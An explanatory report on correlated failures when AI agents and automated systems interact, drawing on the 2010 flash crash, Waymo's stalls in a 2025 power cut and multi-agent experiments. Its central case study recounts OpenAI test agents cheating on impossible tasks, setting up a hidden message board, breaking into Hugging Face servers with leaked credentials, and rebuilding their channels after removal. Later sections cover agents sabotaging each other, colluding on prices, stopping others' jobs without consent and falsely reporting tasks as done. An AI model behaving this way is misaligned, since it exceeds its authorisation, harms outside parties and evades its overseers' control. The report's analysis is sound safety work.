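A population can change even if none of its members learns. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 sales agents, of which 10 are pushy and the rest polite. Every week the firm copies agents that sell well and drops agents that sell badly, so the ratio of pushy to polite agents rises by 10%. After 49 weeks, customers and other firms' agents face a population that is mostly pushy, though a test of any single agent would give the same result as on the first day.

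Galla and Farmer point out that when α = 0, their learning rule becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. The shares of different types of agent can therefore cycle or become chaotic, just as a learning player's moves can.

Safety measures also exert selection pressure. Anderson argues that if operators break up groups of misbehaving agents, the surviving groups will tend to be more persistent and better hidden. Anderson gives the example of agents at OpenAI that rebuilt an unauthorised message board after the company had wiped it without knowing it was there. This case shows that such a group can be persistent, but not that repeated removal makes groups more persistent. Anderson also says there is mixed evidence that groups drift towards more ambitious goals, since these agents kept to the modest aim of finding answers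 to their tests.

### Training agents to work together

Retraining can change how an agent treats other agents in ways its developers did not intend. AI companies train models to work as subagents that carry out parts of a task for a coordinating agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents. The evidence comes from the company's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

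In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that models that had learned to collaborate through an official tool began to improvise other channels when the tool was switched off. OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A test early in the run would therefore have underestimated what the finished model would do.

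Agents also changed course because of what they read during a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had reasoned it should not harm real systems without permission. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part.

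OpenAI infers that the training caused this behaviour. The rise in serious cases during training fits that explanation, but the agents could also have discovered that help from others earns higher rewards. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and says it would help to know whether they had similar subagent training.

OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but this training may have side effects. Anderson expects that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold their goals more firmly and become harder to correct. Anderson also reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels in a business simulation after Anthropic trained them to resist hostile agents. A model that has learned to distrust other agents might ignore a legitimate warning from one, so combinations that worked with the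 old model would need retesting with the new one.

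## How does the environment cause joint failures?

Systems that exchange no messages can still affect each other, because each acts on an environment that the others sense. The old car without a radio sends nothing to the van at the crossroads, but when the car slows down, the van's camera detects it and the van slows down too. The environment can also put many systems under the same stress at once. A hailstorm makes every vehicle near the crossroads stop, and the queue they form can hold up an ambulance that a single stopped vehicle would not have delayed.

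### Traces in shared places

Kopetz and colleagues call an information flow stigmergic if one system changes the state of the environment and another system senses the change later. The term comes from biology, where it describes how termites coordinate their building by responding to what other termites have built. Drivers on a busy motorway can signal with indicators and horns, but one of their main sources of information is how other vehicles move.

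Suppose a cleaning robot in a warehouse leaves the floor wet, and forklift trucks avoid wet aisles. The forklifts then dirty the dry aisles, the robot moves to the dirtiest aisle, and the forklifts change their routes again. This forms a feedback loop, although the machines exchange no messages. A network message normally arrives as it was sent, but a trace left in the environment can change before another system senses it. The floor dries faster in summer, and a leaking pipe can wet an aisle that no robot has cleaned. An engineer therefore needs to model the floor as well as the machines to predict the forklifts' routes.

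Kopetz and colleagues call such a flow a hidden channel if the sender does not know about it and the designers have left it out of their models. For example, the chip in a smart card gives off electromagnetic radiation that an attacker can measure. Kopetz and colleagues advise designers to map the planned flows of information and search the map for loops. They concede that this has limits, because the description of a system's interface leaves out what happens behind it.

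### The share-price crash of 6 May 2010

Prices in a financial market work like traces, since every trade can move them and every trader watches them to decide what to trade next. An electronic trader can make more than 1,000 trades in a second, so this loop between trades and prices can run through many rounds before a person notices. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, with no news that could explain the fall.

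According to a joint report that September by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traders were already nervous when an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. These resales raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though no more investors wanted to hold the contracts than before.

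A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other trading runs at 50,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells what the program sells, its sales settle at about 4,900 a minute. If other traders resell each contract five times within the minute, each of the program's sales adds six trades to the volume, and its sales settle at about 9,800 a minute, twice as many, because it treats the reselling as a sign of demand.

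An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange gave buyers time to return, and futures prices began to recover, but trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too sharply to be trusted. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together they withdrew most of the offers to buy and sell. The remaining orders were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to be used, and some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Prices then rebounded. According to Kopetz and colleagues, the market settled about half an hour after the crash began, still well below its earlier level.

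Accounts differ on what set off the crash. The futures exchange, CME, objected that the selling program made more than half its sales while prices were recovering. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept. A 2016 analysis by Aldrich and co-authors found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash and judged the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. Kopetz and colleagues draw on that analysis but write that conclusive evidence was still missing after six years, because nobody had a precise record of the sequence of events and analysts could not see the specifications of the trading programs.

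This dispute is mainly about the trigger. A loop between trades and prices can amplify many triggers, so identifying the one that started this crash would not protect the market from the next crash. The missing specifications matter more to whether such failures can be assessed in advance. If analysts with six years of hindsight could not reconstruct how one combination of programs failed, an engineer at a single trading firm had little chance of predicting the failure.

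### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A shared stress does the most harm when every system reacts to it by using the same limited resource. Kopetz and colleagues describe this in a factory where a single serious fault sets off a shower of alarms. Each sensor sends its alarm over a shared channel and sends it again if no acknowledgement arrives in time. For example, 3,000 sensors might raise an alarm at once on a channel that can deliver 1,000 messages a second. If each sensor waits one second before repeating, 2,000 alarms are still waiting after the first second and their sensors send them again, so the queue grows to 4,000 messages although nothing else has gone wrong. Resending lost messages normally works well, but in this situation it can make the channel collapse.

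In a similar case, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and driverless taxis run by Waymo froze in the middle of rides (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Videos on social media showed several of them stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and they take turns. The cars occasionally request a confirmation check before going ahead. Because the power cut affected nearly a third of the city, many cars met dark lights within a short time. Their requests spiked and created a backlog, and Waymo writes that the delayed responses added to the congestion in some cases.

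Waymo does not give the number of requests, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. If 20 people each need half a minute to answer a request, they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, a car usually gets its answer within half a minute. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. A tester who sent one car to one dark traffic light would miss this problem, because the car would get a prompt answer and drive on.

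Waymo's account confirms that simultaneous requests caused delays, but does not show that they caused most of the stopped cars. It gives no figures for how long cars waited or how many got stuck. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights, and says its cars crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. The company has an interest in this explanation, but a power cut that large would probably have caused traffic jams even without driverless cars.

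A post from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent. A helper might respond to a car that has no room to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for help.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. In December each car followed the same procedure, but more cars needed help at once. Waymo paused its service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun sending the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests,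 but a mistake in that information could cause a correlated failure across the fleet.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, tests at OpenAI combined a shared stress with a hidden channel. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own virtual computer to keep them apart, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store.

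The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of about 1,300 agents. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

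The stress came from the exercises. METR estimates that 30 to 40% of them are impossible because the specified weakness cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents went on to discuss with each other. Large numbers of agents were therefore stuck at the same time, and many began to look for a way to cheat.

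The agents communicated through the software store. It did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents that searched it for a way to cheat noticed traces that other agents had unintentionally left when fetching from it. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the store to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

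Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the exercise. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check this. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check, and some began to look for clues at Hugging Face, which hosts data from similar tests.

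On 10 July, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract private data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent confirmed that this worked, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR counts roughly 700 participants in all.

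According to the company's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator access. The new agents came from a separate test run, but their environment was no longer the one OpenAI had set up. Resetting the agents without resetting the shared store does not restore the original configuration.

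Other companies' models have behaved similarly. Anderson summarises an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this case less serious than OpenAI's. However, it is harder to prevent in one respect, because a company can rebuild its own software store but cannot control what agents leave on public websites.

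### Did the group make its members behave worse?

Being in the group may have made the agents behave worse, or the group may have brought together agents that were already misbehaving. Testing each agent alone could have revealed the danger only in the second case.

There is good evidence that the board brought together agents that were already inclined to misbehave. The agents on it were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and they usually found it while looking for ways to cheat. Agents had also taken similar steps with no sign of encouragement from others. For example, during a training run in May, an agent that could not find a file it needed tried to get it from Hugging Face with a login token that somebody had left exposed.

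Other evidence suggests that the group changed what its members did. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, so that others might learn how the scoring worked. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. Agents that cared only about their own scores would have let others take these risks, but METR did not notice agents exploiting each other's work in this way. The willingness to help could still have come from earlier training in teamwork, in which case the message board only gave the agents an opportunity to act on it.

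Many agents may also have joined the attack because it looked useful. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. The model labeled 97 as interested in how the scoring worked, 25 as directly assigned by another agent and 21 as wanting to help the group. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack.

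Agents in the group sometimes restrained one another. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another forbade it on ethical grounds, and the first agent complied. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

The evidence suggests that the agents were ready to cheat before they met, and that the group made their cheating far more harmful. An agent working alone might well have tried a stolen password, but METR judges that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of what the group did. It is less certain that the group made its members more willing to cheat. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same agents the same impossible tasks with a store that hides their traces from one another, and compare the results. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such an experiment.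 OpenAI has restricted access to the model that was mainly responsible, and METR was unable to run it.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, agents that kept going for days, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. Both positions could be true, because a company can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the particular instance.

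Researchers had described this kind of failure before it happened. Anderson cites two earlier papers. One warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has, and the other warned that misaligned agents could form "rogue swarms". OpenAI had also seen it in its own systems. In late May, one of its teams observed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity brought the store down, and investigators found that someone had taken over its administration.

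According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI had also left its monitoring of the agents' reasoning off for these tests. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the records, the system flagged the activity early enough to have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

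Nobody could have predicted that agents would misjudge how OpenAI scored the test, that one of them would find exposed passwords on 10 July, and that hundreds would then attack a company that had nothing to do with their tasks. The claim that open systems have too many configurations to list applies to details like these, but it does not show that the harm was unforeseeable, because some safeguards work whatever the details are. If the store had hidden each agent's activity from the others, the agents could not have used it as a message board, whatever they wanted to discuss.

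Waymo's case shows that foreseeing a kind of failure may not be enough if its scale is misjudged. The company had a procedure for dark traffic lights, but the procedure could not handle simultaneous requests for help from so many cars.

A safeguard can also be too specific to the last incident. After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared password that agents had used, blocked the known weak points in the store and restricted the requests agents could make to it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

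## What happens when AI agents are put together in experiments?

Researchers who set up their own groups of agents can make the kind of comparison that is missing for the Hugging Face incident. They can give the same task to one agent and to ten, or change only the model. To assess combinations in advance, an engineer also needs to know whether the results hold for untested groups.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

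Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Anthropic did not tell the copies about each other. Each task made sense by itself, but at most one copy could complete its task. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

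With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and disguised their own programs to protect them from attack. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to stop. But most runs with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

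In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and later reversed this. A tester who checked only how each run ended would miss the lockouts and might think that newer models get along better. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

A truce may also disappoint the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and handed over the program, so two of the three users would have found that their agents had given up the job.

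Anthropic built the conflict into the task, so the results do not show how often agents receive incompatible orders. But the company based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and two colleagues who don't know about each other's plans could easily create the same situation.

### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic also asked teams of agents to build a fantasy game. In an early version, 30 agents using the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Duplicate names are easy to fix, but the tendency to make the same choice does more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received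 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

Something similar happened with a model from another company. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the computer game Minecraft. Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point, although they could message each other. They spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing food. An agent named Ada became their leader because it came first in the list of agents. An engineer testing these agents one at a time would have had no reason to consider the order of the list.

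Anthropic's pricing game is harder to interpret. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Buyers in this kind of game go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents could exchange private messages, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

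When Anthropic removed the private messages, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competition would also lead to equal prices, especially among copies of one model. Unlike competing sellers, colluding sellers keep their prices well above cost, but Anthropic does not report the price levels. If the agents were colluding, blocking private messages did not prevent it.

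Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these copies, because they will have different histories and often different makers. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that small biases in single models grew into a biased consensus when agents debated, and that mixing different agents made this shift less abrupt. Results from groups of copies may therefore not hold in an open system, where the interacting agents usually come from several companies.

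### Facts that do not affect the decision

A group can also fail because its members don't pool what they know. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Each agent sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, but together they have four for Ben and three for Ann. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups of people often get it wrong because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

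Anthropic tested groups of four agents on 400 such problems per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Random choice would have been right half the time. The models were capable of solving the problems, since a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case.

Anthropic writes that performance on this task rises with the model's intelligence. But the results look more like one large jump than a gradual rise, and someone who had tested all the other models would not have predicted 85% for Mythos 5.

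In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar by comparing them, but nobody had told it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical in general would help them with the lying scout but hurt them in the hidden-profile groups, where the right answer depends on trusting one member who disagrees. Mythos 5 did best at both, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. But a developer who tests only for the problem they fixed could easily make the other worse.

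### One agent for everyone, or one each

In most of these experiments, agents had the same instructions or a common goal. In an open system, each agent is more likely to work for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this arrangement in four simulated settings:

- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the fragments of words in which AI companies measure the use of their models.
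- Programmers want their changes included in a software release, but there is not enough time on the shared test machines to check all the changes.
- Urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full, so booking one of them means moving somebody else's appointment.
- A group of people place a joint food order or book a trip together.

Paliskara and colleagues compared teams with one agent per person to a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, in 77 scenarios. Teams whose members could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With a token budget, a coordinator using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value and a team 30%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

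In one budget scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. One researcher needs results for a launch decision on Monday, while another says Friday is fine. The coordinator receives both messages, but in a team, the second researcher's agent has to find out about the launch and then hold back its own user's jobs. If no agent does this, the team can use up the budget on jobs that never finish. The larger teams' low scores were most closely associated with this kind of waste.

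Agents built on different models also failed in different ways. Teams of GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a tester who measured only the total value of the finished work would have counted the interference as an advantage. The counts are less certain than the scores because an AI model judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human judgements.

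In the clinic, when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, a GPT-5.6 Sol team booked 92.8% of patients correctly and the coordinator booked 96.8%. When patients gave the facts over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's was 92.6%.

Opus 5 teams often had the facts but did not act on them. In the scenarios with several calls, at least one agent had all the information it needed by the end of the run for 80% of the patients the teams missed. When Paliskara and colleagues stopped these teams from sending messages but still let them read the clinic's shared notes, their success rate rose from 69.5% to 81.0%. In the budget setting, which had no shared notes, the same change lowered the value Opus 5 teams achieved from 30% of the best possible to 7%. Testing only one of the two settings would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

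### Remedies that work in one setting and fail in another

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent that directs the others and has no jobs of its own. This raised the scores of Claude teams of every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did even better than the coordinator. But the lead was told to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator was told "Do your best for everyone", so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions.

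The software-release setting allows a better comparison, because Paliskara and colleagues tested a lead and clearer instructions separately. In the hardest scenario, four changes need a total of 130 minutes on a test machine that is available for 105, so the team should drop the least valuable change. The table gives the value of the released changes as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

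| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with written rules for setting an order | 81 | 58 |
| Team that knows the order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| Team that knows the order and has instructions to drop the last change | 83 | 95 |
| Team with a lead that also knows the order and drops the last change | 95 | 96 |

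A lead without guidance made both teams worse. Knowing the order of priority was enough for Opus 5 to come close to the best plan, but Sonnet 5 also needed the instruction to drop the last change. That instruction seems to have made Opus 5 worse. The last three rows are based on only four or five runs each, so the exact figures could easily change. Even so, an engineer who tested the remedies only on Opus 5 would probably have picked one that helps Sonnet 5 much less.

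A lead did not help with group orders either. Paliskara and colleagues reran runs that had failed because the final order ignored one person's request. When only a lead could place the order, 47.4% of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed. In most of the failed runs and most of the successful ones, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message reached it. When the ordering system rejected orders until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the reruns succeeded.

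The company that runs an ordering system could introduce this rule without knowing whose agents will use the system. A lead agent is harder to arrange, because somebody must appoint it and the other agents must accept its decisions. Paliskara and colleagues note that a lead may not be available when groups of agents form by themselves.

### Group size

Problems don't always grow steadily with the number of agents, so an engineer can't reliably extrapolate from tests of small groups. In the token-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Even so, an engineer who had watched a team of four would not have expected most agents in a team of sixteen to be inactive.

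Anthropic varied the size of its game-building teams from 10 to 80 agents. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but many of these conflicted with each other and the agents abandoned them.

Teams of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely because the agents rarely touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. The three newer models would look equally good at coordinating if judged by accepted changes alone. Every model produced poor games, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

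*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports on the largest groups. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, chosen at random. At each step, one agent receives a list of all the others' opinions and chooses which opinion to hold. It is not told to agree with anyone and has no memory of earlier steps.

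De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested follow the same formula. The probability that an agent picks the first of two opinions is ½(tanh(βm) + 1), where m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The function tanh is S-shaped, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of picking that opinion, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 1, the chance is 60%, about the same as the current share. With β = 3, it is 77%, so the majority tends to grow.

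A whole group agrees within a reasonable time only if β is higher than about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so groups above a certain size practically never agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied.

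The limit generally rises with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But GPT-4o's limit was less than a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, even though GPT-4o came out later. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, since De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. All these models are now old, and choosing between two meaningless options is far simpler than real work. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

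Large groups are less likely to agree in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, but in Flint and colleagues' word-choosing game they were usually more predictable than small ones. One likely reason is that agents in the word game know only about their own recent meetings, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents see everybody's choice. An engineer therefore has to know how agents are connected, as well as how many there are, to predict the effect of adding more.

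### Groups that do better than single agents

Groups can be very effective when their members don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, while a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

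The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents did, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the code that the separate agents had been searching. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within that code. The group's main advantage was that its agents could choose where to look, build their own tools and specialise. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so it makes sense for a company to use both methods.

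Communication can also help when agents can build on each other's discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and had them work on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many problems as four times that number of agents working separately, and this advantage increased with team size. A team could also reliably solve a problem that no single agent could. Park and colleagues add that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

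The benefits are less consistent in ordinary programming. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents using two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from the single agent's in only one of the four comparisons. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports that using several agents could improve results by 81% or make them 70% worse, depending on the task.

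These results are compatible with those of Paliskara and colleagues. Agents searching for flaws share a goal, and one agent's success takes nothing away from the others, whereas agents that share a budget have to give something up for the group to do well. But engineers can rely on this distinction only if they know the type of task in advance. A group searching for flaws might later have to share a limited number of test machines.

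### Live agents and longer runs

Most of these experiments ran for hours in simulated settings. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents for two weeks in conditions closer to real use. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with a lasting memory, email, and chat channels shared with people and other agents. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

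Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, got stuck in loops that wasted resources, and spread unsafe practices and libellous claims to other agents. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

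Shapira and colleagues call their study exploratory. One example is enough to show that a failure can happen, but eleven chosen cases can't show how often such failures happen or whether they would happen with other models. The study also reveals little about what agents do when left alone, because people started most of the agents' actions, and the tasks agents scheduled for themselves often failed to run because of bugs.

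The company Emergence AI has run longer simulations with less human involvement. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that the most important behaviour can take weeks or months to develop, so short tests miss it. Fortune (2026) reports on five of the company's simulated societies, each meant to run for 15 days. The society of Claude agents was stable and had no crime, whereas the society of Grok agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each society was run only once, so nobody can tell how much of this difference came from the models rather than chance.

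Repeating such experiments takes a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of their scenarios as a test set called MAMUBench. Running all 74 once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens. The study's usual 20 runs per scenario would use about 68 billion tokens for one model in one arrangement. Results also go out of date quickly. The paper appeared in October 2026, the same month Vals AI published its tests of a newer version, Opus 5.5.

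## How many configurations would have to be assessed?

An open system can form far more combinations than MAMUBench has scenarios. A simplified configuration records only the version of each system and which systems are connected. With n systems and v versions of each, there are vⁿ ways to choose the versions. The systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is either connected or not, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of connection. The number of configurations is therefore vⁿ × 2^(n(n−1)/2).

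With three versions of each vehicle, the three vehicles at the crossroads have 27 × 8 = 216 configurations. Six vehicles have about 24 million, and ten have about 2 × 10¹⁸. At a million tests a second, testing every configuration of ten vehicles would take about 66,000 years.

This total depends heavily on what can vary. If all vehicles within radio range always connect to each other, only the versions differ. Ten vehicles then have 59,049 configurations, which would take less than a tenth of a second to assess at the same speed. If the connections can vary but the vehicles are all of one model, it doesn't matter which vehicle has which place in the pattern. That leaves about 600 billion configurations, which would take a week to test. For twenty such vehicles, the number is over 10⁴⁸.

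A full description also includes internal states, the order of events and the environment. If each of ten different vehicles can be in eight internal states, the total rises by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion. If each vehicle sends one message, the messages can arrive in 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. The order can matter, as it did for deadlock in the seat-reservation program. Light, rain, road surface and radio reception, with three levels each, add a factor of 81, which brings the total to about 7 × 10³⁵. This growth in joint states, known as state explosion, is also a problem for automatic verification. The total overstates the work, because many of these configurations will never occur and many others will behave alike. However, an engineer still needs a reason to leave any of them out.

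### Why open membership removes the upper bound

These totals are finite because n and v are fixed. In an open system they are not fixed, and *A Taxonomy of Modeling Approaches for Systems-of-Systems Dynamic Architectures* (Mohsin, Janjua and colleagues, 2019) notes that designers do not know all the future members. Any total they calculate will increase when another member or software version is added.

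Kabir and Papadopoulos state that the configurations are infinite. This is best read as a claim about future versions, since there is no limit to how many makers may release. The number of vehicles at any moment is finite, and a crossroads has room for only so many. Positions and speeds have infinitely many values, but this is also true of a single car, and authorities still approve single cars.

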